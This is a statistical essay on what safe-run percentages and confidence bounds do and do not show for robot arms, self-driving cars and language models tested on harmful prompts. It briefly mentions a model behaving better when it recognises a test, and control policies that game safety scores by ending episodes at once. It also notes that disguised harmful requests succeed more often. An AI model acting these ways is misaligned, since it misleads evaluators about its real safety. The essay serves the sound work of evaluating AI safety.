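# What a percentage of safe rollouts does and does not tell us

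## What is counted when runs are called safe

A safe-run percentage is the percentage of sampled runs that a test scores as safe. Developers of robots, self-driving cars and language models all report such figures. The conclusions a reader can draw from them depend on what the testers ran, how long they ran it, and what they counted as a failure.

Three different tests could each produce 498 safe runs out of 500, or 99.6%. In the first, a laboratory robot arm starts from 500 sampled positions, moves for ten seconds each time, and twice leaves the region its engineers allow. In the second, a car drives 500 city trips of about twenty minutes each and hits something on two of them. In the third, a language model receives 500 harmful prompts, refuses 498 and answers two.

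A run, or rollout, is one execution of a system from a given start to a fixed end, such as the arm's ten seconds, the car's trip or the model's answer. The initial condition is the state or prompt from which the run starts. For the car, it includes the place, the hour, the weather and the traffic. The horizon is how long the run lasts before it is scored. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, treats a run as a chain of T steps, with chance disturbances from the environment at every step. A function assigns the whole chain a 1 if it fails and a 0 if it does not.

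A failure criterion determines whether a run counts as safe, and two reasonable criteria can classify the same run differently. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) defines failure as leaving the safe region at any time before the horizon ends. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, check their simulated aircraft only at touchdown, when its position, speeds, pitch angle and leg contact must all be within limits. An aircraft that swings wildly on the way down and then settles passes the touchdown check, though it may well have left the safe region in the air.

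For language models, the criterion usually needs a judge. In *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, another language model, GPT-4o, scores each answer 1 if it fulfils the malicious intent of the prompt and 0 if it refuses. The unsafe rate is the average score over the prompt set. Some answers do both in part, such as a refusal followed by half of the instructions, and the judge still has to score them 0 or 1. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates the failure from the procedure that detects it, since the procedure can miss failures or flag acceptable answers. With two failures in 500 answers, one wrong verdict changes the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2% or 0.6%.

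### The average behind the percentage

The test distribution is how the testers chose their inputs. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs the system receives in use. The two often differ by design. All 500 prompts in the language-model example are harmful, while ordinary users mostly ask for other things. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), about half of the start states are inside the region that a learned model predicts to be safe, and the rest are outside it. That split is useful for checking the prediction, but there is no reason to expect a robot in use to start in those proportions.

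Each input *x* has a per-input failure probability *q(x)*, the chance that a run fails when the same input is repeated. Let *D(x)* be the share of input *x* in the test distribution. The failure probability is then the average

*p* = Σ *D(x)* · *q(x)*,

where the sum runs over all inputs. The safe-run percentage is an estimate of 1 − *p*. How far the estimate may lie from the truth after 500 runs is a matter for confidence bounds.

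Suppose that 90% of the car's trips are on dry roads, where it fails once in a thousand trips, and 10% are on snow, where it fails on 3.1% of them. Its average failure rate is 0.09% + 0.31%, or 0.4%. In a town where half of the trips are on snow, the same car fails on 1.6% of them overall. Jiang and Yang measure landing safety in the same way, by taking the chance of a safe landing under each fixed operating condition and averaging it over a stated distribution of conditions.

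The weights matter as much as the failures. Xingyu Zhao illustrates this with software faults, some of which surface only once in about 5,000 years of use. A hundred such faults together cause 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that surfaces every five years causes 0.2. Counting the inputs on which a system fails therefore does not measure *p* unless each input is weighted by how often it occurs.

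### Which input, and which outcome on a repeat

Test results vary by chance because the inputs are randomly drawn and because repeated runs on the same input can differ. A language model samples its words, and a robot meets slightly different friction or sensor noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise, and combines them using the law of total variance, under which the variance of a score equals the variance of the per-input averages plus the average of the variances within each input.

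Two systems with the same *p* can fall at opposite extremes of this division. One always fails on one input in a thousand and never on the rest, while the other fails once in a thousand tries on every input.

| | Concentrated failure | Spread-out failure |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input failure probability | 100% on one input in 1,000, 0% on the others | 0.1% on every input |
| Average failure probability | 0.1% | 0.1% |
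| Chance that an input fails again after failing once | 100% | 0.1% |
| Share of inputs that fail at least once in 1,000 repeats | 0.1% | about 63% |

A test that runs each sampled input once cannot distinguish the two systems. Either has about a 61% chance of passing 500 independent single runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains that with one sample per prompt, the observed failure rate of that prompt can only be 0 or 1. The difference between the systems is large for the people who use or attack them. Engineers can find a concentrated failure, reproduce it and perhaps repair it, but anyone who knows the input can also trigger it at will. When failures are spread across inputs, there is no bad input to remove, and an attacker who resubmits any harmful prompt a thousand times will probably get an answer.

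Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of average accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same average accuracy as one that fails at random. They propose running each task several times and computing (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of successes on that task. The index is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds at the task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It hardly helps at failure rates as low as those in the table, where the concentrated system scores 1 and the spread-out system scores about 0.996. Rerunning the inputs that failed would distinguish the two systems much faster.

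Whether the choice of prompts adds uncertainty depends on what the testers want to measure. In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. If the testers care only about the 500 harmful prompts, the only uncertainty comes from how the model's responses vary when those prompts are repeated. But if the prompts represent thousands of others, a different 500 might have given a different figure, and repeating the original prompts can't remove that uncertainty.

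The division between the two sources of chance also depends on what counts as an input. Xingyu Zhao distinguishes a demand, such as a particular question, from the many ways users word it. Suppose that, for every question, a model always fails on one wording in a thousand. If a tester treats each wording as a separate input, the failures are concentrated in one input in a thousand. If the tester instead treats the question as the input and lets the wording vary between runs, every question has a 0.1% chance of failure. Both descriptions are correct, so a report of per-input failure probability needs to state what was held fixed.

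### Ten seconds, a trip, an hour

The arm and the car both score 99.6%, but the arm's runs last ten seconds and the car's last twenty minutes. To compare them, we can convert both percentages to failures per hour if we assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that a run that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next second. An hour holds 360 ten-second runs, so the arm's chance of getting through it without failing is 0.996³⁶⁰, or about 24%. Its failure rate is −ln(0.996) × 360, or 1.44 failures an hour. An hour holds three of the car's runs, which gives 0.012 failures an hour, or one in about 83 hours. The arm's hourly failure rate is therefore 120 times the car's, even though their percentages are the same.

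If the arm starts afresh every ten seconds from a newly sampled position, the assumption is unnecessary, because 360 runs at 0.4% each give 1.44 failures on average. But if it keeps working without a reset, the same 498 safe runs are consistent with very different failure rates over an hour. Both failures may have happened in the first second, from awkward starting positions, and an arm that survives that second may be stable. An hour-long run would then fail about 0.4% of the time. Or the joints may warm up and begin to slip after ten minutes, in which case nearly every hour-long run fails and no ten-second test can reveal it.

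Aviation has a settled convention for calculating the risk of failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, normally divides the probability of a failure condition during a flight of average length by that length in hours. The result is an average over the whole flight, including both dangerous and quiet minutes.

Researchers disagree about the hazard rate for AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that it is constant when task length is measured by the time a human needs. Success then falls exponentially with length, and each agent has a half-life. In 2026, Ord concluded that the hazard more likely declines as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show this. If tasks have different but constant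 hazards, the successes at great lengths come mostly from the easy tasks, so the pooled curve flattens even though no single task has become safer with time. Repeated runs of the same tasks can show how much tasks of a given length differ. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, the probability that two runs both succeed equals the probability that one does; if all tasks of that length are alike, it is the square of that probability. These papers are about finishing tasks, but converting a safe-run percentage into an hourly rate for uninterrupted operation also assumes a constant hazard.

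Changing the horizon can also change how systems compare. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) retrained a simulated robot's control policy on human corrections, once with the corrections alone and once with the original demonstrations mixed in. When each run could last 1,200 control steps, or one minute, success from ordinary starts fell by 30.0 percentage points with corrections alone and by 16.5 with the mixture. Under a stricter cutoff of 1.1 times the average demonstration length, the losses were 33.2 and 30.9 points, so the mixture's advantage shrank from 13.5 points to 2.3. Extra time cannot lower the success rate in these runs, which measure task completion, but it cannot raise the rate when leaving a safe region at any moment counts as failure.

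A language model has no natural unit of time for counting failures, so the unit may be one answer, a whole conversation or a resolved request. The failure rate depends on which unit is used. If answers fail independently 0.4% of the time, a conversation of ten answers contains at least one failure about 3.9% of the time.

### How bad the two failures were

The percentage gives every failure the same weight. One of the car's two collisions may have scraped a bumper and the other killed a pedestrian, and the figure would still be 99.6%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the harm done by AI agents as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and some catastrophic.

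Aviation deals with this by setting a separate limit for each class of harm. Under the FAA guidance, a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to about one in a thousand per flight hour. The limit is about one in 100,000 for major conditions and one in ten million for hazardous ones. For catastrophic conditions, which normally mean several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, it is one in a billion.

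Rabanser and colleagues instead combine the frequency and severity of violations in a single score. They multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high harm, and subtract the result from one. Two low-severity violations in 500 runs give 0.999 and two high-severity ones give 0.996, a difference few readers would notice. High harm counts four times as much as low harm on this scale, whereas the aviation limits for minor and catastrophic conditions differ by a factor of a million. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging hides rare catastrophes.

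Xingyu Zhao gives a hypothetical claim for a customer-support model that states most of these elements in one sentence: the users, the unit, the severity and the standard of proof. The operator accepts a given version for billing disputes only if the upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher per conversation is below 2.5%.

### Four things that change the figure's meaning

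The choice of inputs determines which average the test estimates. Rare events may not appear in 500 runs, however serious they are. A shared cause, such as one faulty software update, can make many runs fail together, so 500 runs carry less information than 500 independent runs would. Even a small failure probability produces many failures when a system is used heavily. At a million answers a day, a failure probability of 0.4% means about 4,000 failures daily.

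## What a count of safe runs can bound

The arm, the car and the language model each failed twice in 500 runs, but another 500 runs of any of them could well produce no failures, or four. To allow for this variation, statisticians use the count to calculate an upper confidence bound. This is a ceiling on the failure probability, calculated by a method that sets the ceiling too low at most a stated share of the time. The calculation is simplest when the test produced no failures.

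### No failures in *n* runs

Suppose that a system has failure probability *p* and that its runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not change the odds on any other. The chance that *n* runs are all safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

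*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is very nearly 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Safe runs, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.597% | 0.6% |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Ten clean runs are thus compatible with a system that fails a quarter of the time. The formula also gives the number of clean runs needed to show that the failure probability is below a given level. It takes 59 for 5%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. Each further tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many runs.

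### Two failures in 500

When some runs fail, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing so few failures. The upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the value of *p* at which two or fewer failures in 500 runs would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the value at which two or more would have that chance. For the arm, the car and the model, the interval runs from 0.048% to 1.44%. At a million answers a day, the language model might therefore produce anywhere from about 500 to about 14,000 failures daily. If only the upper bound matters, the whole 5% can go to that end, which lowers the bound to 1.25%.

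A more familiar method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and here it gives −0.15% to 0.95%. A negative failure probability is impossible, and the upper end is too low. After a test with no failures, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the system never fails. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject it for this reason in *CORE-RL*. Their method is for a buyer who receives a control policy from a vendor and can see only its inputs and outputs. The buyer computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound and accepts the policy only if the bound is no higher than the failure probability the buyer can tolerate. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95%, the policy passes with no failures in 59 runs, one failure in 93, two in 124 or three in 153.

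### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level describes the method. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This does not imply a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

If a company runs 100 systems 500 times each, and ninety of them fail in 0.6% of runs and ten in 0.01%, then on average 4.4 of the worse systems and 9.5 of the better ones finish without a failure. Each of these 14 or so systems gets the bound of 0.597%, but about 32% of them have a true failure rate of 0.6%, which is above the bound. This is consistent with the method's 95% guarantee, because each of the ninety worse systems had less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Working out how many of the passing systems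 are bad also requires knowing how many bad systems were tested.

### Stopping at a good moment

These bounds also assume that the testers fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails in less than 5% of runs, when its true failure rate is exactly 5%. If the developer commits to any one of the four tests listed above, such as 93 runs with at most one failure, the system has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer instead watches the results and stops at the first of the four tests that the system passes, the chance rises to 10.6%. If the developer can keep adding runs indefinitely, the system is certain to pass eventually, because its running failure rate fluctuates and will at some point be low enough. Discarding failed batches also raises the chance of passing. A developer who restarts the 59-run test after every failed attempt has a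 39% chance of getting a batch with no failures within ten attempts.

A tester who checks the results after every run needs a bound that holds at every sample size at once. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) derives one from a betting argument. For example, a gambler could start with $1 and bet before each run that it will be safe, at odds that would be fair if the failure probability were 5%. If the real failure probability is 5% or higher, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. The tester can therefore declare the failure probability below 5% as soon as the gambler reaches $20.

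How long that takes depends on how much the gambler bets. A gambler who bets everything multiplies the money by 1/0.95 with each safe run and reaches $20 after 59 of them, the same number as in the zero-failure bound, but goes broke at the first failure. A more cautious gambler might gain 2.5% on a safe run and lose 47.5% on a failure. Reaching $20 then takes 122 safe runs if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 26 more. With one failure the test takes 149 runs, against 93 for a test of fixed length, because it allows the results to be checked after each run. Tangri and Calliess's method adjusts the bets as results come in.

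A developer who tests every new version has the same problem on a larger scale, because the 5% chances of a wrong approval add up across versions. Tangri and Calliess set a single error budget for the whole life of the system. In the simplest form of their scheme, the first test may use half of the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the budget. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the tenth version would need 151 clean runs to show a failure probability below 5%, while a single test needs 59. Their full method wastes less of the budget because it passes the share of a successful test on to later ones.

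### Starting from a belief

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the system meets its requirement, but it needs a prior, a statement of how likely each value of *p* was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, because updating it only requires addition. If the prior for the probability of a safe run is Beta(*a*, *b*), then after *S* safe runs and *F* failures it becomes Beta(*a* + *S*, *b* + *F*).

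Jiang and Yang apply this to their simulated landing controllers with the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every safe-landing probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They require a safe-landing probability of at least 95% and approve a controller when the probability that it meets this requirement reaches 95%. To show the effect of sample size, they compare 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200, both 100% safe. Under their prior, the first controller meets the requirement with probability 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, and the second with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰¹, or 99.997%. A controller with no failures reaches the approval threshold after 58 landings, one fewer than the classical bound requires.

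They tested twelve controllers, saved at different stages of training, with up to 100 landings each. One of them landed safely 95.7% of the time, so a rule that only compared the percentage with 95% would have approved it. The Bayesian calculation gave it a 57% probability of meeting the requirement, and the verdict was to continue testing. Only one controller, with 99.0% safe landings, was approved. Nine failed, and the results for the other two were still inconclusive after 100 landings.

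Jiang and Yang recompute this probability after every landing and may stop any time from the 30th on. The posterior probability does not depend on why testing stopped, but the share of bad controllers that win approval does. Under their rule, a controller can win approval within 100 landings if it has no failures in the first 58 or exactly one in the first 92. (The paper reports that the successful controller won approval at landing 74, which does not fit the stated rule.) A controller just short of the 95% requirement wins approval in one of these ways about 7.8% of the time. Jiang and Yang leave measuring false approvals to future work.

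The uniform prior has little effect here, because a hundred landings are enough to test a 95% requirement. The prior matters much more when the required failure probability is tiny and the test produces no failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, including details the assessor chose only for mathematical convenience.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

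The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is 1.14 million years for one unit or 114 years for 10,000 units running side by side.

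Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

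Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence allows. A reasonable amount of testing also can't establish independence at the levels required. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures, and the system would look hundreds of times safer than it is.

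The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, engineers could test a system to the same requirement in 1.3 years if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. With one input a month, testing would take 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be shortened this way.

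Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the assessor started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). It therefore has an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. Counting runs instead of hours gives nearly the same result. After 500 safe runs and with a uniform prior, the chance that the next 500 are all safe is 501/1,001. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore observe a billion such hours first, or have strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

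Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can realistically collect. They complained that readers had attributed to them a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though neither pair of researchers had claimed a single limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

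Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, brought the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a run, the number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no worse than this is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that they are probably no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they are safer would take far longer. If their true rate is 20% lower than the human rate, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, the margin of error must be no larger than the difference between the two rates. Under a Gaussian approximation, the margin after *n* miles is 1.645 × √(8.72 ×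 10⁻⁹/*n*). It shrinks to the required 2.18 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after about 5 billion miles and some 43 deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to the Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, but at 43 deaths the exact upper limit is only about 2% higher. The blog Driverless Future argues that the unit should be the fatal crash, because one crash can kill several people, and arrives at 291 million miles. With either correction, the required mileage is still too high for a test programme to complete before the cars go on sale.

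### Taking credit for the design

Developers usually know more about a system than its test record shows, and Bayesian inference can use that knowledge. But a full prior specifies much more than anyone knows. Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% sure that this car's fatality rate is at or below the engineering target." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

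For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior is simple. Let *ε* be the engineering target, *θ* the assessor's confidence that the car meets it, and *b* the rate that the test has to rule out. The prior puts probability *θ* exactly on *ε*, and the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *b*, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is good start at *θ* to 1 − *θ*, and each safe mile multiplies them by about *e*^(*b* − *ε*). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the required mileage is

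*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*b* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues set *b* to the human rate and *ε* to a target one hundred times safer. They work out the cases of 10% and 90% prior confidence, and the formula gives the others.

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
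| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence (*θ*) that the target is met needs almost exactly the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who starts with 90% needs a quarter of that mileage, and one who starts with 95% needs none, because that prior already assumes the conclusion the driving was meant to support. The saving comes entirely from *θ*, so the dispute is about what could justify a *θ* of 90%.

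Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor's prior confidence could come from the car's architecture. A simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning can be verified by conventional methods. The assessor could then ask what fraction of similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. But Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument in 1993 and found it weak. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. For a whole car, though, a success would mean a fatality rate one-hundredth of the human rate, and demonstrating that for a single model by road testing takes about 27 billion miles without a death. No one could collect eight such successes before the first car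 goes on sale, so the 90% has to depend on the simplicity of the subsystem and the quality of its verification. Zhao and colleagues accept that how to support such strong priors is still an open question.

Once people have died, the method can also require more miles than the classical one. With 43 deaths on record, showing that the death rate is at least 20% lower than the human rate takes 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, about sixteen times the classical figure. That many deaths are very hard to reconcile with a car that meets its target, and the assessor has claimed no knowledge about rates between the target and the bound. A prior that is cautious for one question can also be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case for the confidence in a bound differs from the worst case for the average failure rate, and that swapping the two makes a system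 look safer than the evidence allows.

### What has to be true of the runs

All of these calculations, classical and Bayesian, assume that the runs are independent, that the system stays the same, that the inputs come from the distribution of interest, and that the scoring is correct.

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the chance of a clean record assumes that runs are independent. When runs share a cause of failure, the bound is too low. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent. The bound also holds only for the test distribution. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others.

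Strictly, a repaired program is a new program, and a bad repair can make it worse by any amount, so the old record may not count in full after a change. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much credit it can give the new version, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles from the table, and the company then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if 80% sure, about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. The last figure is so high because the 90% confidence in the engineering target applied to the old version, and it carries over to the new one only through the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

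Errors in scoring cause errors in the bound. If the grader notices only half of the failures, 500 runs with none reported show that the rate of *noticed* failures is below 0.6%, but the true rate may be as high as 1.2%. If the grader never notices some kind of failure, no number of runs can bound its rate. GS and colleagues count a run as failed if it either breaks the safety limit or misses its goal, in order to catch policies that avoid every safety violation by ending the episode almost at once. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and its verdicts more important.

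## How test inputs, shared causes and volume of use change the figure

Suppose that the language model's 500 harmful prompts were of two kinds. Easy ones ask outright for something harmful, and the model answers 0.01% of them. Hard ones disguise the request, perhaps as a scene in a novel, and the model answers 4%. With 450 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, the failure probability is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.41%,

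so a tester should expect about two failures in 500. Now suppose that half of the harmful prompts that real users send are hard. The failure probability in use is then

0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.0%.

The rate is almost five times as high as in the test, just as the car failed more often in the snowier town. It is also well above 1.44%, the upper limit of the confidence interval for two failures in 500 runs.

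### Correcting for a different mix

A tester who knows both mixes can correct the figure. Let *D(x)* be the share of input *x* in the test, *U(x)* its share in use, and *q(x)* its per-input failure probability. The failure probability in use is

*p*ᵤ = Σ *U(x)* · *q(x)* = Σ *D(x)* · [*U(x)*/*D(x)*] · *q(x)*.

The second form is an average over the test distribution, with each input weighted by *U(x)*/*D(x)*. To estimate *p*ᵤ, the tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs. In the example, a hard prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an easy one has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Two failures in 500 runs, both on hard prompts, give an estimate of 2 × 5/500 = 2.0%.

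This estimate depends almost entirely on the 50 hard prompts, so it is much less certain than readers might expect from 500 runs. Two failures in 50 are consistent with a failure probability of 0.5% to 13.7% on hard prompts, so these prompts could add about 0.2 to 6.9 percentage points to the failure rate in use. With ten failures in 250 hard prompts, the range would be about 1 to 3.6 points. Zhao notes that testers can sample failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, as long as they reweight the results afterwards.

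Reweighting can't correct for inputs missing from the test. If 1% of the harmful prompts in use are in a language the test didn't include, *D(x)* is zero for those prompts and their weight is undefined. The model might fail on none of them or all of them, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.0%. Missing inputs matter more for a safer system. If a model fails on one tested input in a million, an untested 1% of use could raise its failure probability by a factor of 10,000.

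Weighting whole classes also assumes that the model fails as often on the hard prompts in the test as on the hard prompts in use. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues on an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, whose accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Two prompts that a tester puts in the same class can therefore have very different failure probabilities. If a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, *q(x)* itself differs between test and use, and no choice of weights will correct the estimate.

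### How far the average can move

A tester who can't estimate the weights may still have some idea of how much the two mixes differ. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

*d* = ½ Σ |*U(x)* − *D(x)*|,

which is the smallest share of the test's inputs that would have to change to produce the mix in use. In the example it is 40%, because 40 of every 100 prompts would have to change from easy to hard. Each replacement can alter the failure probability by at most the difference between the worst input and the best, so

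|*p*ᵤ − *p*| ≤ *d* · (*q*max − *q*min) ≤ *d*.

The first bound gives 0.4 × 3.99, or 1.6 percentage points. This equals the change from 0.41% to 2.0%, because every replacement swaps one of the safest prompts for one of the most dangerous. But a tester who already knew the failure probabilities of both classes would hardly need a bound. A tester who didn't could use only the second bound, which allows a failure probability in use of up to 40.4%. For that bound to guarantee a change of less than 0.1 points, the two mixes would have to differ in fewer than one input in a thousand. Verifying this for free text would require a nearly complete description of what users type.

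### The operational profile

Software engineers call the deployment distribution an operational profile. In 1993, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed that developers estimate how often users will use each function of a program and test the functions in proportion. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They define reliability as the probability that a model completes its next *n* tasks without a failure when the tasks come from a stated profile. To estimate it, they sort tasks into domains and subdomains, measure the success rate in each, and weight each rate by how often users bring that kind of task.

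The paper's reasoning domain contains yes/no questions about short passages and multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions and 55.2% of the exam questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Weighting these scores by three of the paper's profiles gives the following success rates.

| Share of exam questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
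|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

A user who mostly asks yes/no questions would notice little difference between the two models, but a student practising for reading exams would find GPT-4o far worse. GPT-4o's exam score of 55.2% is doubtful, though. In the table it is the lowest of the four models tested, but in the paper's description of its plots, GPT-4o ranks above two of the others on the same questions. It is therefore safer to use the table to show how the mix of questions affects reliability than to judge GPT-4o.

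The profiles are also invented. The 51.7% only reflects the relative sizes of the two question sets, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say such stand-ins are unsuitable for real deployments. In a simulation where they knew the true success rate was 58.6%, they compared weights based on dataset sizes with the true profile. With thousands of samples, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 0.5 points using dataset sizes and by 0.7 using the true profile. Knowing the true profile did not help here because both mixes had nearly the same average success rate. A change in the mix matters only if it moves use towards tasks that fail more often, or away from them.

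A real profile has to come from data on use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data available. Zhao notes that building a profile is hard because logs contain few examples of rare but important tasks, privacy rules limit what a company may keep, and only some users leave feedback. Zhao recommends describing each profile's gaps and, because use changes, dating it.

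When the log is short, an assessor can estimate a range for each class's share of use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language models, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model for this. If *m* of the *M* requests in a log belong to a class, the model puts the expected share of that class between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior belief. With *s* = 2, a class that accounts for 10 of 20 logged requests gets a share between 45% and 55%. For a class that never appears, the upper limit is 9% after 20 requests and 0.1% after 2,000. The range only reflects uncertainty about the prior, so it is narrower than a confidence interval for the share.

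### Fifty requests in ten wordings

Even with the right mix of inputs, 500 runs may give only as much information as a much smaller number of independent runs. Suppose the tester wrote only 50 harmful requests and worded each in ten ways to get 500 prompts. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. Let *r* be the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same request. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other and 1 if they always match.

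A single result has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). The sum of *m* results from the same request has variance *m*σ², plus *r*σ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which together make *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. With *k* independent requests there are *n* = *km* runs, and the variance of the sum is *k* times as large. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

(σ²/*n*) · [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

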